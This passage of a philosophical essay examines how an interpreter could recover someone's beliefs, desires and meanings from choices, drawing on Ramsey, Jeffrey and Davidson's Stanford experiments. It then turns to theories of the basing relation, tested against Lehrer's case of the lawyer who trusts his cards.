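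These prices also limit what he can sensibly pay for a ticket on rain that the seller refunds if the barometer falls. His overall probability of rain is an average of his probabilities with and without a fall, so this ticket should be worth less than 40 to him. Suppose he would pay 60. Someone could sell him both refundable tickets and pay him 40 for a promise of 100 if it rains. Kurt would then lose 40 euros if the barometer fell and 20 if it didn't, whether or not it rained. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Nobody can make one against a person whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability.

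### Ramsey's method

The interpreter calculated Kurt's probabilities by assuming she knew what money was worth to him. Without that assumption, she faces a problem like the one about belief and meaning. She can observe only Kurt's choice, which depends on both how likely he thinks rain is and how much he wants the money.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way around this in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He began by looking for something that the agent thinks exactly as likely as not. Suppose Kurt prefers a bicycle to a radio and cares how a coin lands only because of what he wins. The interpreter lets him choose between two bets. One gives him the bicycle on heads and the radio on tails, and the other does the reverse. If he thought one side more likely, he would want the bicycle on that side. So if he is indifferent between the bets, he must think heads and tails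 equally likely. The interpreter can conclude this without knowing how much he prefers the bicycle.

She can now use the coin to measure how much he wants things. Suppose he is indifferent between a bet that gives him prize A on heads and D on tails, and one that gives him B on heads and C on tails. Since he gives heads and tails the same probability, A and D must have the same total value for him as B and C. The difference in value between A and B therefore equals the difference between C and D. By repeating this with other prizes, she can build a scale of utility, or strength of desire, that has equal intervals and an arbitrary zero and unit, like a thermometer's.

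Finally, she can use this scale to measure his other beliefs. If he is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives him A if it rains and C if it doesn't, the probability he assigns to rain is the difference in utility between B and C, divided by the difference between A and C.

The method works only if Kurt's preferences are consistent. If he prefers A to B and B to C, for example, he must prefer A to C. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, points out that Ramsey required people to be rational in how their desires and beliefs combine but not in what they ultimately value. Kurt therefore doesn't need a good reason to want the radio.

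### Gambling for pennies at Stanford

In the spring of 1954 Davidson tested a version of Ramsey's method at Stanford with the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had already tried to measure the utility of money at Harvard by having people bet small sums on a kind of poker with dice. They assumed that their subjects' subjective probabilities matched the true odds, and worked out utilities from the bets. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, objected that there was no more reason to assume this than to assume that each extra cent was worth the same to the subjects and work out the probabilities from the bets.

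In their own experiment, each subject chose between two gambles for small amounts of real money. One choice was between a gamble that would win 5 cents or lose 10 and a gamble that would win 16 cents or lose 22, with the same chance event deciding both. Mosteller and Nogee had usually let people choose between gambling and not gambling, so anyone who enjoyed gambling would have seemed to value the prizes more. The Stanford subjects usually had to gamble whichever option they took, so this enjoyment mostly cancelled out.

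The experimenters also needed an event that subjects would treat as having an even chance. Moscati explains in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that earlier psychologists had found that people distort even simple probabilities. Davidson and his colleagues therefore used a die with nonsense syllables instead of numbers on its faces.

Davidson and colleagues gave losing 4 cents a utility of −1 and winning 6 cents a utility of 1. For each subject, they then looked for the amounts of money with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. If these six amounts were equally spaced in value, the subject should also make certain other choices, which the experimenters could check. They concluded that they could measure utility on a scale with equal intervals for some individuals in suitable circumstances. They treated each person as a separate experiment and didn't claim that the result held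 for most people. They also made a first attempt to measure subjective probabilities using utilities measured this way, and called the results extremely tentative.

The subjects' beliefs sometimes changed before they could be measured. Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017) describes how a run of wins made people optimistic and a run of losses made them pessimistic. Some grew attached to a syllable that had come up three times in a row. In response, the experimenters delayed the payments and changed the die after each throw. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) starts from the fact that people sometimes choose differently when they face the same options again in apparently the same circumstances. Davidson later said that defining preference by behaviour makes decision theory "eminently testable, and palpably false".

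An interpreter who sees someone reverse a choice can say that his beliefs changed, that his desires changed or that he made a mistake. She can narrow down these explanations by controlling the conditions, as the Stanford experimenters did, but she still has to assume something about what he wants. The experimenters, for example, assumed that everyone preferred more money to less and thought it unnecessary to test this systematically. That was surely safe with students playing for pennies, but it would be less safe with someone who wanted to lose politely to a friend.

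The experimenters also assumed that they and the subjects understood the gambles in the same way. The psychologist Ward Edwards had investigated whether people choose differently when a description of a bet mentions the loss before the gain. Davidson came to think this was a special case of a general problem. A subject chooses between options described in words, so his choice shows what he believes and wants only if the experimenter knows what those words mean to him.

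### Preferences among sentences nobody has translated

Kurt's interpreter can't assume that she knows this, because she doesn't speak German. She could hardly offer him a bet, since she wouldn't know whether he understood its terms. In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson proposed that she start from a different attitude, preferring one sentence to be true rather than another. Kurt might prefer "Die Sonne scheint" to be true rather than "Es regnet". Davidson thought this was a good place to start because an interpreter can detect such a preference without knowing what either sentence means. *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, by Rabinowicz, quotes his explanation from "The Structure and Content of Truth" (1990). The interpreter has to work out Kurt's beliefs, desires and meanings together from many of these preferences.

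Davidson based his method on a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who did without gambles. Jeffrey treated the desirability of a statement as an average over the ways it might turn out to be true. Suppose s and t can't both be true, and at least one of them has some probability. Then

V(s or t) = [P(s) × V(s) + P(t) × V(t)] ÷ [P(s) + P(t)],

where V stands for desirability and P for subjective probability. For example, if Kurt would be delighted to inherit a house and mildly pleased to inherit a clock, "I inherit the house or the clock" is only a little better than "I inherit the clock" if he thinks the house very unlikely.

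An interpreter can use this rule to get probabilities from desirabilities. "It will rain or it won't" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens. Jeffrey gives it a desirability of 0 because it is no news to Kurt. By the rule, the desirabilities of "it will rain" and "it won't rain", weighted by their probabilities, must average 0. If "it will rain" has a desirability of 3 for Kurt and "it won't rain" has a desirability of −2, his probability of rain must be 0.4, since 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2. If "it won't rain" had a desirability of −3, his probability of rain would be 0.5. Jeffrey showed how an interpreter who doesn't start with these numbers can derive them, within limits, from a rich enough set of plain preferences.

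She can't apply the rule until she knows which of Kurt's words mean "or" and "not". Davidson noticed that she can find this out from Kurt's preferences. If Kurt would rather have a sentence true than a tautology, he can't also prefer its negation to a tautology, because the two have to average 0. Davidson's test uses the connective "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke and write as "|". If "|" means "not both", then "s|s" means "not s", and "t|(t|t)" is a tautology, because t and its negation are never both true. The interpreter therefore looks for a connective in Kurt's language such that when he prefers s to t|(t|t), he doesn't also prefer s|s to it, and when he prefers t|(t|t) to s, he doesn't also prefer it to s|s. The desirability of s|s must also vary with s. "And", "or" and "not" can all be defined in terms of "not both", so once she has found this connective she can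 identify the others.

Rabinowicz shows that this test isn't strict enough. "Neither … nor" would pass it, because "t|(t|t)" would then be a contradiction, which has no desirability, so there would be no preferences to violate the conditions. An easy fix is to also require that Kurt rank some sentence against t|(t|t). An expression like "it is improbable that both" might pass too. Rabinowicz suggests that the interpreter can guess that she has found "not both", carry on, and revise her guess if Kurt's other preferences make no sense.

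He thinks another difficulty is more serious. Jeffrey's method relies on a mathematical proof that requires far more propositions than any language has sentences, so Davidson can't simply replace propositions with sentences. An approximate version might be enough for interpretation, but someone would have to prove it works. Davidson never thought people actually interpret one another this way. He wanted to show how beliefs, desires and meanings depend on one another. He admitted that ordinary interpreters never have enough evidence of this kind and always have plenty of other kinds.

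Suppose the interpreter has probabilities for all of Kurt's sentences but still doesn't know what most of them mean. She can interpret sentences about his surroundings much as she did "Es regnet", by seeing what makes him more confident of them. For sentences further from observation, she uses conditional probabilities. In Davidson's example, a sentence about a patter on the roof should make a sentence about rain more probable. She learns from these probabilities what Kurt counts as evidence for what, which helps her work out what his more theoretical words mean.

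She therefore has the same difficulty in crediting Kurt with good reasoning as she had in crediting him with reliability about rain. If she takes one of his sentences to mean "the air pressure is falling" partly because he treats it as evidence of rain, she hasn't independently found that he uses evidence about air pressure sensibly. Davidson also says that an interpreter must "project our own logic" onto the speaker. His theory describes someone who reasons perfectly, so the interpreter has to allow for any confusion on Kurt's part when she applies it to him.

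### When a euro is worth more in the rain

Kurt's choice between 40 euros for certain and 100 if it rains implied that his probability of rain was 0.4, assuming a euro is worth the same to him in any weather. But suppose he sells ice cream from a van and earns little on wet days, so every euro is worth twice as much to him then as on dry days. If p is his probability of rain, the bet is worth 200p, since it pays only in the rain. The certain 40 euros are worth 80 if it rains and 40 if it doesn't, which averages 40(1 + p). If he is indifferent, 200p = 40(1 + p), so p is 0.25.

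The choice alone doesn't show whether his probability for rain is 0.4 or 0.25. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which the agent receives it. The choice fixes only a combination of belief and desire. If a euro in the rain is worth k times as much to him as a euro on a dry day, his odds on rain (the probability of rain divided by the probability of no rain) multiplied by k must equal 2/3. The interpreter can raise k as much as she likes and still predict the same choice, as long as she lowers the odds in proportion.

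Ramsey avoided the problem by setting up his scale with an event that the agent doesn't care about. This works for a coin toss, but the interpreter wants to know what Kurt thinks about rain, which affects his whole day. Davidson objected that although an experimenter can pick convenient events, a general method of interpretation has to work for whatever people have beliefs about.

She could instead try to find out what money is worth to Kurt in the rain. If he will work an extra hour on a wet day for half what he asks on a dry one, a euro may well be worth twice as much to him when it rains. But he may ask for less on wet days because he has nothing better to do. To rule this out, she has to assume that his free time is worth the same to him in both kinds of weather, which is the sort of assumption she was trying to avoid. She could also ask him how likely he thinks rain is. His answer would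 be good evidence, but it goes beyond his choices, and she has to understand his words and trust him to use it.

Jeffrey's theory doesn't require money to have a constant value, because "I get 40 euros and it rains" and "I get 40 euros and it stays dry" are different sentences, each with its own desirability. But it doesn't fix probabilities uniquely either, because different combinations of probabilities and desirabilities can account for the same preferences. Davidson was content with this, as he was with rival interpretations that fit a speaker's words equally well.

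His comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius is hard to accept when the question is whether Kurt is justified. A Fahrenheit reading and a Celsius reading can both be correct for the same afternoon. But if Kurt has good evidence that it rains on 40 per cent of days like this one, a confidence of 0.4 is reasonable and a confidence of 0.25 is too low. So unless there is a fact about which of these two levels of confidence he has, there is no fact about whether his confidence is reasonable.

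The assumption about money has less effect on what we conclude Kurt treats as evidence. If a euro is worth twice as much to him in the rain, the price he would pay for the refundable ticket implies a probability of rain given a fall of 2/3 instead of 0.8. When the barometer falls, he stands to gain 20 euros in the rain, worth 40 dry-day euros, or to lose 80 on a dry day. His implied probability of 2/3 is still much higher than 0.25, his implied probability of rain overall. A fall in the barometer multiplies his odds on rain by six on either assumption, from 2/3 to 4 if a euro's value is constant and from 1/3 to 2 if it doubles in the rain. An interpreter who is wrong about the value of a wet-day euro can therefore still be right that Kurt takes a falling barometer to support rain, and right about how strongly.

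This holds as long as the value of money to Kurt depends on the rain but not separately on the barometer. Without some such restriction, we may be unable to tell from his preferences even whether he regards one thing as evidence for another. Rabinowicz reports Isaac Levi's proof that, in Jeffrey's theory, if two sentences are independent on one probability assignment that fits an agent's preferences, they are not independent on infinitely many others that also fit them.

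| | Probability, if the barometer is irrelevant | Desirability | Probability, if the barometer is evidence | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls, rain | 1/4 | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Barometer falls, no rain | 1/4 | −1 | 1/6 | −1.5 |
| No fall, rain | 1/4 | −1 | 1/6 | −1.5 |
| No fall, no rain | 1/4 | −1 | 1/6 | −1.5 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the probability of rain is 1/2 whether or not the barometer falls, so Kurt thinks the barometer has nothing to do with the rain. With the other probabilities, rain has a probability of 2/3 overall and 3/4 given a fall, so he takes a fall as evidence of rain. Yet both interpretations rank all the sentences built from these cases in the same order. For example, "it will rain" has a desirability of 1 on one interpretation and 0.75 on the other, but on both it ranks above a tautology and below "the barometer will fall and it will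 rain".

Levi suggested that Davidson's interpreter could use charity to choose between such interpretations. Rabinowicz doubts that she can do this while she is still looking for "not both", because she can't yet compare Kurt's beliefs with her own. She could use charity later, once she had begun to translate. But if she then decided that he took the barometer seriously because any sensible person would, she would be assuming what she wanted to find out.

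### The same odds from weather records and from numerology

Suppose the interpreter has somehow settled all this, and Kurt's probability of rain given a falling barometer is 0.8. His neighbour Greta has the same probability. Kurt got his from forty years of local weather records, in which rain followed four out of every five falls, while Greta got hers by turning the letters of "barometer" into numbers and adding them up. They will pay the same price for the refundable ticket, and nobody can make a Dutch book against either of them.

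The interpreter could tell them apart by offering more bets. She might offer each of them a ticket on rain that the seller refunds unless the barometer falls and the weather records turn out to be forged. Kurt should pay much less than 80 for this ticket, but Greta has no reason to lower her price. A ticket that depended on a mistake in Greta's arithmetic should lower her price but not his. With enough such bets, the interpreter could work out what each of them takes to support what, including that Greta gives weight to numerology.

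She still wouldn't learn from the bets that Greta is wrong to do so. The laws of probability require Greta's degrees of belief to fit together, and they may. If she is certain that numerology predicts the weather, it is coherent for her to bet accordingly. Some philosophers who think of justification as coherence might say that she is justified if numerology fits well enough with her other beliefs. But most people would judge from what they know about weather records and numerology that Kurt has good evidence for his 0.8 and Greta doesn't.

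The interpreter could look at the weather instead of the bets. If it rains after four falls in five, both probabilities are accurate, so she would have to check how well Greta's sums predict other things. A reliabilist would want this information, and Greta's bets could not provide it, however many she made. An internalist would be more interested in what Greta has read and heard about numerology. He might judge her less harshly if everyone she trusted had told her it worked and she had never seen it fail.

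The bets also don't show how either of them will respond when the barometer falls. Davidson acknowledged that his theory is static, in that it describes someone's attitudes at one time and not how he takes in new information. Kurt might assign rain a probability of 0.8 conditional on a falling barometer, yet see the needle drop and feel no more confident of rain than before because he has planned a picnic. Even if his confidence did rise to 0.8, he might have the records in mind but be confident because of something else. The records would then not be his reason for expecting rain, because a person believes something for a reason only if that reason helps to cause the belief.

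## The superstitious lawyer and the reason a belief rests on

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that reasons for acting are causes. Colin's wish to be home by six gave him a reason to vote for acquittal, but that may not be why he voted to acquit. Even a complete list of his beliefs and desires wouldn't settle whether it was. Davidson concluded that the word "because" adds a claim about causation. If Colin voted to acquit because he wanted to be home by six, that wish helped to cause his vote.

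Many of Davidson's contemporaries thought that reasons couldn't be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example of Gilbert, who knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. On the older view, this explains why he knelt without citing his decision as a cause. One argument for that view was that a cause must be distinct from its effect, while a decision to kneel is connected with kneeling by its meaning. Davidson replied that such connections depend on how we describe events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true because of what the words mean, but the fire still had a cause. He also denied that we must know a law before we can identify a cause. Anyone can see that a stone broke a window without knowing exactly how hard a stone has to hit. He challenged his opponents to say what, if not causation, distinguishes the reason an agent acts for from a reason he merely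 has.

The same argument applies to beliefs. *Basing is Conjuring* (Neta 2015) describes So-Hyun, who sees a hairless dog and recalls that dogs like that are typically Chinese Cresteds. At the same moment, her friend Adede points to the dog and says it is a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun now has two independent reasons for believing this. She may be relying on what she sees, on what Adede says or on both, and an interpreter who knows only that she has both reasons can't tell which.

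### When a reason causes a belief in the wrong way

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire give him a reason to let go and cause him to lose hold of the rope, but he doesn't let go for that reason, because he doesn't let go intentionally. Davidson thought that a reason must cause an action in the right way, but he despaired of saying what the right way was.

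Philosophers call this the problem of deviant causal chains, and it arises for beliefs too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him, so he drops his tea and scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but it isn't his reason for that belief.

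A good reason can cause a belief without being the reason the belief rests on. Jewell (2015), in *Believing for Reasons*, gives an example. Someone hears thunder, which makes him nervous, so he trips, looks up and sees lightning. Thunder is an excellent reason to believe that there is lightning, and here it causes him to believe it, but his reason for believing it is that he saw the flash. So it isn't enough to require that the cause also be a good reason, even though that would rule out the case of Sylvia, since seeing her is no evidence about anyone's leg.

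Moore favours the reply that a reason must cause a belief in virtue of being a reason for it. The thunder had its effect because it was frightening, and it would have had the same effect even if it had been evidence of nothing. This diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't explain what it takes for something to cause a belief in virtue of being a reason. Most theories of the basing relation are attempts to explain this.

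### The cards and the argument

In 1971 Keith Lehrer published an example meant to show that a belief can rest on a reason that doesn't cause it. Eight murders have taken place. All the evidence indicates that a certain man committed the first seven, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth too. The man's lawyer has absolute faith in the cards. He consults them, reads in them that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, and believes it.

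The lawyer then goes back over the evidence and finds a long and complicated argument that his client didn't commit the eighth murder. The argument is sound, and he recognises this. But the murders are so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been caught. Only the cards overcome this wish, so without them he would go on thinking his client guilty despite the argument.

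Lehrer held that the argument nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent. If so, the lawyer's belief is justified, and since the argument is his only good reason, his belief must rest on it.

Goldman rejected this in a note to *What Is Justified Belief?*. He writes that if he clearly imagines the lawyer holding his belief only because of the cards, "it seems intuitively wrong to say that he knows", or that the lawyer's belief is justified.

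*Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz 1997) sets out three considerations that Robert Audi raised against Lehrer. If the cards had indicated guilt, the lawyer would have falsely believed that his client was guilty. Because of his faith in the cards, he would have believed his client innocent even if the client had been guilty. He would also have believed other falsehoods about the crime if the cards had indicated them, for example that the client's wife did it. Audi thought that a person whose belief is justified by good evidence can't have avoided error by luck alone.

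Korcz replies that all this depends on the cards being unreliable. If they were completely reliable and the lawyer knew it, the argument could make an already justified belief better justified. But this change weakens Lehrer's example, which was supposed to show that the belief rests on the argument because nothing else could justify it. A lawyer who knows that his cards are never wrong has another good reason for his belief, so we can call him justified without supposing that the argument contributes anything.

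Both sides can agree that once the lawyer has found the argument, he has propositional justification for believing his client innocent. They disagree about whether he also has doxastic justification. Goldman's verdict is more convincing as long as we keep to the details of the story, in which the argument does nothing to sustain the lawyer's belief. Lehrer's becomes tempting when we picture the lawyer taking the jury through the argument and answering objections, but then it is hard to believe that the argument isn't helping to sustain his conviction. Anyone who agrees with Lehrer may therefore be imagining a different lawyer from the one he described.

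### Does the lawyer's belief rest on the argument?

Kevin McCain's theory supports Goldman. Roughly, McCain holds that one thing causes another if changing the first would regularly change the second, and causes it directly if this remains true when we hold everything else relevant fixed. On his view, a belief rests on a set of reasons if each is an actual and direct cause of it and together they would be enough to sustain it without its other direct causes.

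In the lawyer's case, if he were persuaded that the argument contains a fallacy but still trusted the cards, he would go on believing that his client is innocent. Without the cards, the argument would not sustain his belief, because his wish to see the killer caught would outweigh it. So his belief rests on the cards alone. McCain can also handle the spilled tea case, since the direct cause of the man's belief about his leg is the pain.

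The restriction to direct causes has an awkward consequence. Suppose the lawyer's argument had moved him after all. It has many steps, and only the last would directly cause his belief in his client's innocence. The fingerprints or alibis the argument began with would not be among his reasons, though he would surely mention them if asked. McCain replies that the belief would still depend on them, even if it didn't rest on them.

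Direct causes can also be deviant. Moore quotes a case from Jesper Kallestrup in which Fiona reads a forecast and believes that tomorrow will be sunny. Because of a glitch in her brain, this belief causes her to believe that she needn't take an umbrella to work. No other thought comes between the two beliefs, so it seems McCain has to say that the second rests on the first, although Fiona did no reasoning. Jewell argues that causal theories may be unable to handle cases of neurological breakdown like this at all.

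Marshall Swain, unlike McCain, tried to keep the connection between reasons and causes and still agree with Lehrer. He held that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief or is what he called a pseudo-overdeterminant. A pseudo-overdeterminant doesn't cause the belief, but would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent and the person had held the belief anyway.

Swain's last condition concerns what would have caused the lawyer to believe in his client's innocence if he had believed it without the cards. He plainly wouldn't have believed it without them, so we have to imagine that his wish to believe his client guilty was too weak to stop him. In that case, the argument would have convinced him. Swain concludes that the lawyer's actual belief rests on the argument. But the imagined lawyer has different feelings from the real one, and it isn't obvious why his reasons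 should be evidence of the real lawyer's.

Joseph Tolliver's objection to Swain involves a physics student who measures a pendulum and finds that it is one metre long. From this she calculates that its period (the time a complete swing takes) is about two seconds. She also knows how to calculate the length from the period. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But according to Tolliver, if she had held both beliefs without measuring the pendulum, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore implies that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the period, even though she measured the pendulum.

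Swain might reply that she would have to make a new calculation to get from the period to the length, and that his theory doesn't allow for such changes. Korcz's counterexample involves no new calculation. In his version, the lawyer's argument is that her client couldn't have got hold of the murder weapon. The cards convince her that he is innocent and that his character is the only reason he is, so she rejects the argument and supposes that he got the weapon somehow. Without the cards, the argument would have convinced her that he was innocent. Swain's theory therefore implies that her belief rests on an argument she rejects.

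On Turri's theory, something is your reason for a belief if it causes the belief in a way that manifests at least some of your cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition to form or keep beliefs in certain circumstances, such as taking what you see at face value or drawing the conclusion of a simple argument. The man with the scalded leg manifests such traits at several points, for instance when he recognises Sylvia, but the whole chain from Sylvia to the pain doesn't manifest any. The lawyer has a settled habit of believing what he reads in the cards, so the cards are his reason. The argument is not his reason, because it doesn't cause his belief.

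Turri's theory needs a limit on which dispositions count. Moore retells the case of Inspector Mallet, who finds the victim's handkerchief in a professor's rubbish bin. The handkerchief makes him think of his aunt, whom he associates with the professor, and he comes to believe, correctly, that the professor is the murderer. Mallet isn't reasoning from the handkerchief. But if his mind regularly worked like this, he would have a disposition to form beliefs in certain circumstances, and the handkerchief would seem to be his reason. Jewell responds by appealing to capacities, which on his view differ from mere dispositions because they have functions and can fail to fulfil them. When the handkerchief makes Mallet think of his aunt, he isn't exercising a capacity whose function is to respond to good reasons.

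Some philosophers explain what a belief rests on without appealing to causes. On a doxastic theory, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes that the reason is a good one for holding it. To deal with his pendulum example, Tolliver adds the condition that, roughly, the person would have become more confident in the belief if she had only just come to accept the reason. The student would become more confident about the pendulum's period on learning its length, but she wouldn't become more confident about the length on working out the period, because she needed the length to work it out. The lawyer thinks that the argument shows his client to be innocent, so Tolliver can agree with Lehrer that the lawyer's belief rests on it.

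Doxastic theories make it too easy for a belief to rest on a reason. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ezekiel believes everything his cult leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. But his belief that it is Tuesday still doesn't rest on his belief in God. Doxastic theories also seem too demanding, since small children believe things for reasons before they have any idea of what a good reason is.

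Korcz has proposed that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief, or if the person judges the reason to be a good one and the reason and the belief themselves led to that judgment. On this account, the lawyer's belief rests on the argument, but Ezekiel's does not rest on his reason, because his judgment came from his leader. Critics find it ad hoc to join two theories with an "or". Korcz answers that people do take account of reasons in two ways, and that it would be odd if carefully assessing their evidence had no bearing on what their beliefs rest on.

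On Ye's view, a belief rests on a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it. The lawyer's reading of the cards causes his belief because he thinks that the cards reveal the truth, so the reading is his reason. He also thinks that the argument supports his belief, but the argument doesn't cause it, so it isn't his reason. The man with the scalded leg never thought that seeing Sylvia was evidence of pain, so seeing her wasn't his reason for believing that he was in pain.

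This avoids most of the counterexamples, but Miracchi Titus and Carter argue in *What the Tortoise Should Do* that theories that rely on linking principles make basing too intellectual and threaten a regress. The title alludes to a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts an argument's premises but won't draw the conclusion until he also accepts that the premises support it, then that all of these premises together support it, and so on without end. Similarly, if the lawyer needs a belief about support to reason from the cards, he may need another to use that one. Ye can answer that the belief about support isn't a further premise and only has to make the cards move him. But it could presumably do so in a deviant way, and then the problem of the climber returns.

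### Reporting a reason or committing oneself to it

All of these philosophers assume that the lawyer's reason is settled before anyone asks him about it. Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, calls this assumption the Spectatorial Conception. It implies that whether a person is justified doesn't depend on what happens when he tries to justify himself. Leite finds the conception in theorists who agree on little else. BonJour, for example, allowed that a person could be justified by the coherence of his beliefs even if he was too stupid to explain how.

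Gilbert Harman held an especially clear version of this view. He thought that much of our reasoning is unconscious, and that our reasons for a belief are the considerations that led us to it when we reasoned. A person who wonders whether something is one of his reasons is therefore wondering whether it influenced him. When he states his reasons, he is reporting hidden causes, and Harman was pessimistic about how often people report them correctly.

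Leite objects that when someone challenges a belief, we don't usually respond by investigating what caused it. If you ask a juror why she thinks a suspect is innocent, she usually thinks about the suspect rather than her own past, considers the case for his innocence and takes a stand on it. We also treat her answer as taking a stand. We may ask whether she is really willing to rest her belief on the word of a convicted felon, which would be a strange reply if she had only reported what caused the belief. Leite concludes that in many cases there is no fact about what a person's reason is before she offers one, and that she makes a reason hers by sincerely offering it.

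Leite therefore holds that being justified ordinarily consists in being able to defend one's belief adequately when someone asks under appropriate conditions. Leite is an externalist about what makes a reason good, and doesn't share the internalist view that people must have access to what justifies them. He denies only that the believer is a spectator of his own reasons.

Jewell also objects to Harman's view on the grounds that we can change our present reasons for a belief but not how we came to hold it. A good example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia, which uses it for another purpose. Someone believes that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because he thinks that Neruda was a revolutionary and that all great poets are revolutionaries. He then sees that this doesn't follow, but comes to believe that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in literature and that everyone who wins it is a great poet.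 He has believed throughout that Neruda was a great poet, but his reason has changed, and an interpreter who knew only how the belief began would get his present reason wrong.

Harman could allow for later reasoning as well as the reasoning that first produced the belief, and in some cases he seems to be right. In an example from Korcz, Wiley has looked at so many pictures of roadrunners that his mind is full of them. He drives into the desert and sees a blur cross the road. He concludes from what he has learned that it was a roadrunner, but sincerely says that he saw the bird clearly. Since he had no clear view, his belief rests on the blur and what he knows about roadrunners, whatever he says. Experiments on self-report suggest that people are often mistaken about what influenced them.

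If the lawyer sincerely says that he believes his client innocent because of the argument, his report is false on Harman's view. On Leite's view, whether the argument is his reason depends on what he has committed himself to. Someone who rests a belief on an argument ought to be ready to give up the belief, or find other grounds for it, if the argument fails. The lawyer isn't ready to do this, because he would still believe in the cards. He may have sincerely made a commitment that he would not keep, as people often do, or he may not have made it at all. It is doubtful that he made the argument his reason just by declaring it.

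Leite's view is more plausible for someone like So-Hyun. She may never have considered whether she was relying on the dog's looks or on Adede, and the answer may be settled only when someone asks. If so, the interpreter can't assume that her own question has no effect on what So-Hyun's reason is. So-Hyun may answer that she recognised the breed herself, and from then on hold her belief for that reason, although she would have answered differently if the interpreter had asked whether Adede knows about dogs.

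### Alston's inputs and Vahid's repair

Leite also criticises Alston, who held that a belief rests on whatever psychological state served as an input to the process that formed it. Vahid (2009), in *Triangulation, content and the basing relation*, examines a version of this view on which the basis is the input to a function that the person's psychology realises. A function pairs inputs with outputs. For example, it might pair the way a street looks with a belief about whether the street is wet. This version seems to exclude deviant chains, because people's psychology realises no function that takes sightings of Sylvia as inputs and yields beliefs about pain in the leg.

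Vahid objects that Alston's way of identifying these functions presupposes what it is meant to establish, and only exchanges one kind of indeterminacy for another. The difficulty arises even when Kurt looks out of the window, has a visual experience of rain along with certain patterns of brain activity, and believes that it is raining. In a passage Moore quotes, Vahid points out that beliefs have lawlike connections with neural patterns as well as with experiences, but nobody would say that Kurt's belief rests on a neural pattern. Alston can say that the belief rests on the input to the function that Kurt's mind carries out. But what happens in Kurt fits both a function from experiences to beliefs and one from neural patterns to beliefs. It is hard to see why we should choose the first unless we already know that the belief rests on the experience.

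Vahid proposes placing a version of Alston's account within a broadly Davidsonian framework. In a book chapter from the same year, *The Problem of the Basing Relation*, he calls his proposal a Davidsonian gloss on causal theories, so he means to keep a role for causes.

Davidson's framework gives an interpreter a principled ground for choosing the function that starts with Kurt's experience, without assuming in advance that his belief rests on that experience. An interpreter who triangulates with Kurt connects his belief with the rain they are both responding to. She describes him as seeing the rain, because this makes his belief intelligible. She knows nothing about his neural patterns, and they wouldn't make it reasonable for him to believe anything, so she has no use for them.

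It is much less clear that the framework can help when an interpreter would mention both candidates. The same dog caused both what So-Hyun saw and Adede's remark, so triangulation connects So-Hyun's belief with the dog whichever she relied on. The lawyer's belief is about his client whether it rests on the cards or the argument, and the interpreter can make sense of it either way, since the lawyer trusts the cards and accepts the argument.

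If she appeals to charity to choose between the argument and the cards, she will choose the argument, because a lawyer who relies on a sound argument is more reasonable than one who relies on cards. She would then conclude that his belief rests on a good reason and that he is justified, although Lehrer has stipulated that the belief rests on the cards alone. So a Davidsonian repair can remove the indeterminacy between an experience and a neural pattern, but when both candidates are intelligible reasons, it either leaves the question open or risks attributing a better reason than the person has.

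A defender could reply that the interpreter has to make sense of everything the lawyer would do, including what he would do if he lost confidence in the cards. This is a good reply, but facts about how he is disposed to reason would then determine what his belief rests on. Vahid later defended a dispositional account of basing in *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, while rejecting earlier attempts to use dispositions to exclude deviant chains.

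### Taking the cards away

To find out what the lawyer relies on, an interpreter who could experiment on him could show him that he had misread the cards and see whether he still believed in his client's innocence. She could also refute the argument without challenging his reading of the cards. Ian Evans has developed this idea into a theory of basing. As Moore describes it, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise the belief when the reason changes.

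| If she withdraws the cards | If she refutes the argument | What the belief seems to rest on |
|---|---|---|
| He gives up the belief | He keeps it | The cards |
| He keeps it | He gives up the belief | The argument |
| He keeps it | He keeps it | Either one is enough, or it rests on something else |
| He gives up the belief | He gives up the belief | Both together |

The lawyer in Lehrer's story belongs in the top row. Lehrer and Tolliver would say that his belief still rests on the argument, so the experiment can't settle their dispute with Goldman. But the result matters to anyone who thinks that a reason must cause or sustain a belief.

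Korcz discusses a case from Jonathan Kvanvig in which the lawyer, if he hadn't read the cards, would have read in the *National Enquirer* that his client was innocent and believed that instead. His actual belief rests on the cards, even though he would have had the same belief without them. Similarly, a timer turns on a lamp at seven even if someone was waiting to switch it on by hand in case the timer failed. So to test whether the lawyer's belief rests on the cards, the interpreter must withdraw them and also keep him away from the newspaper.

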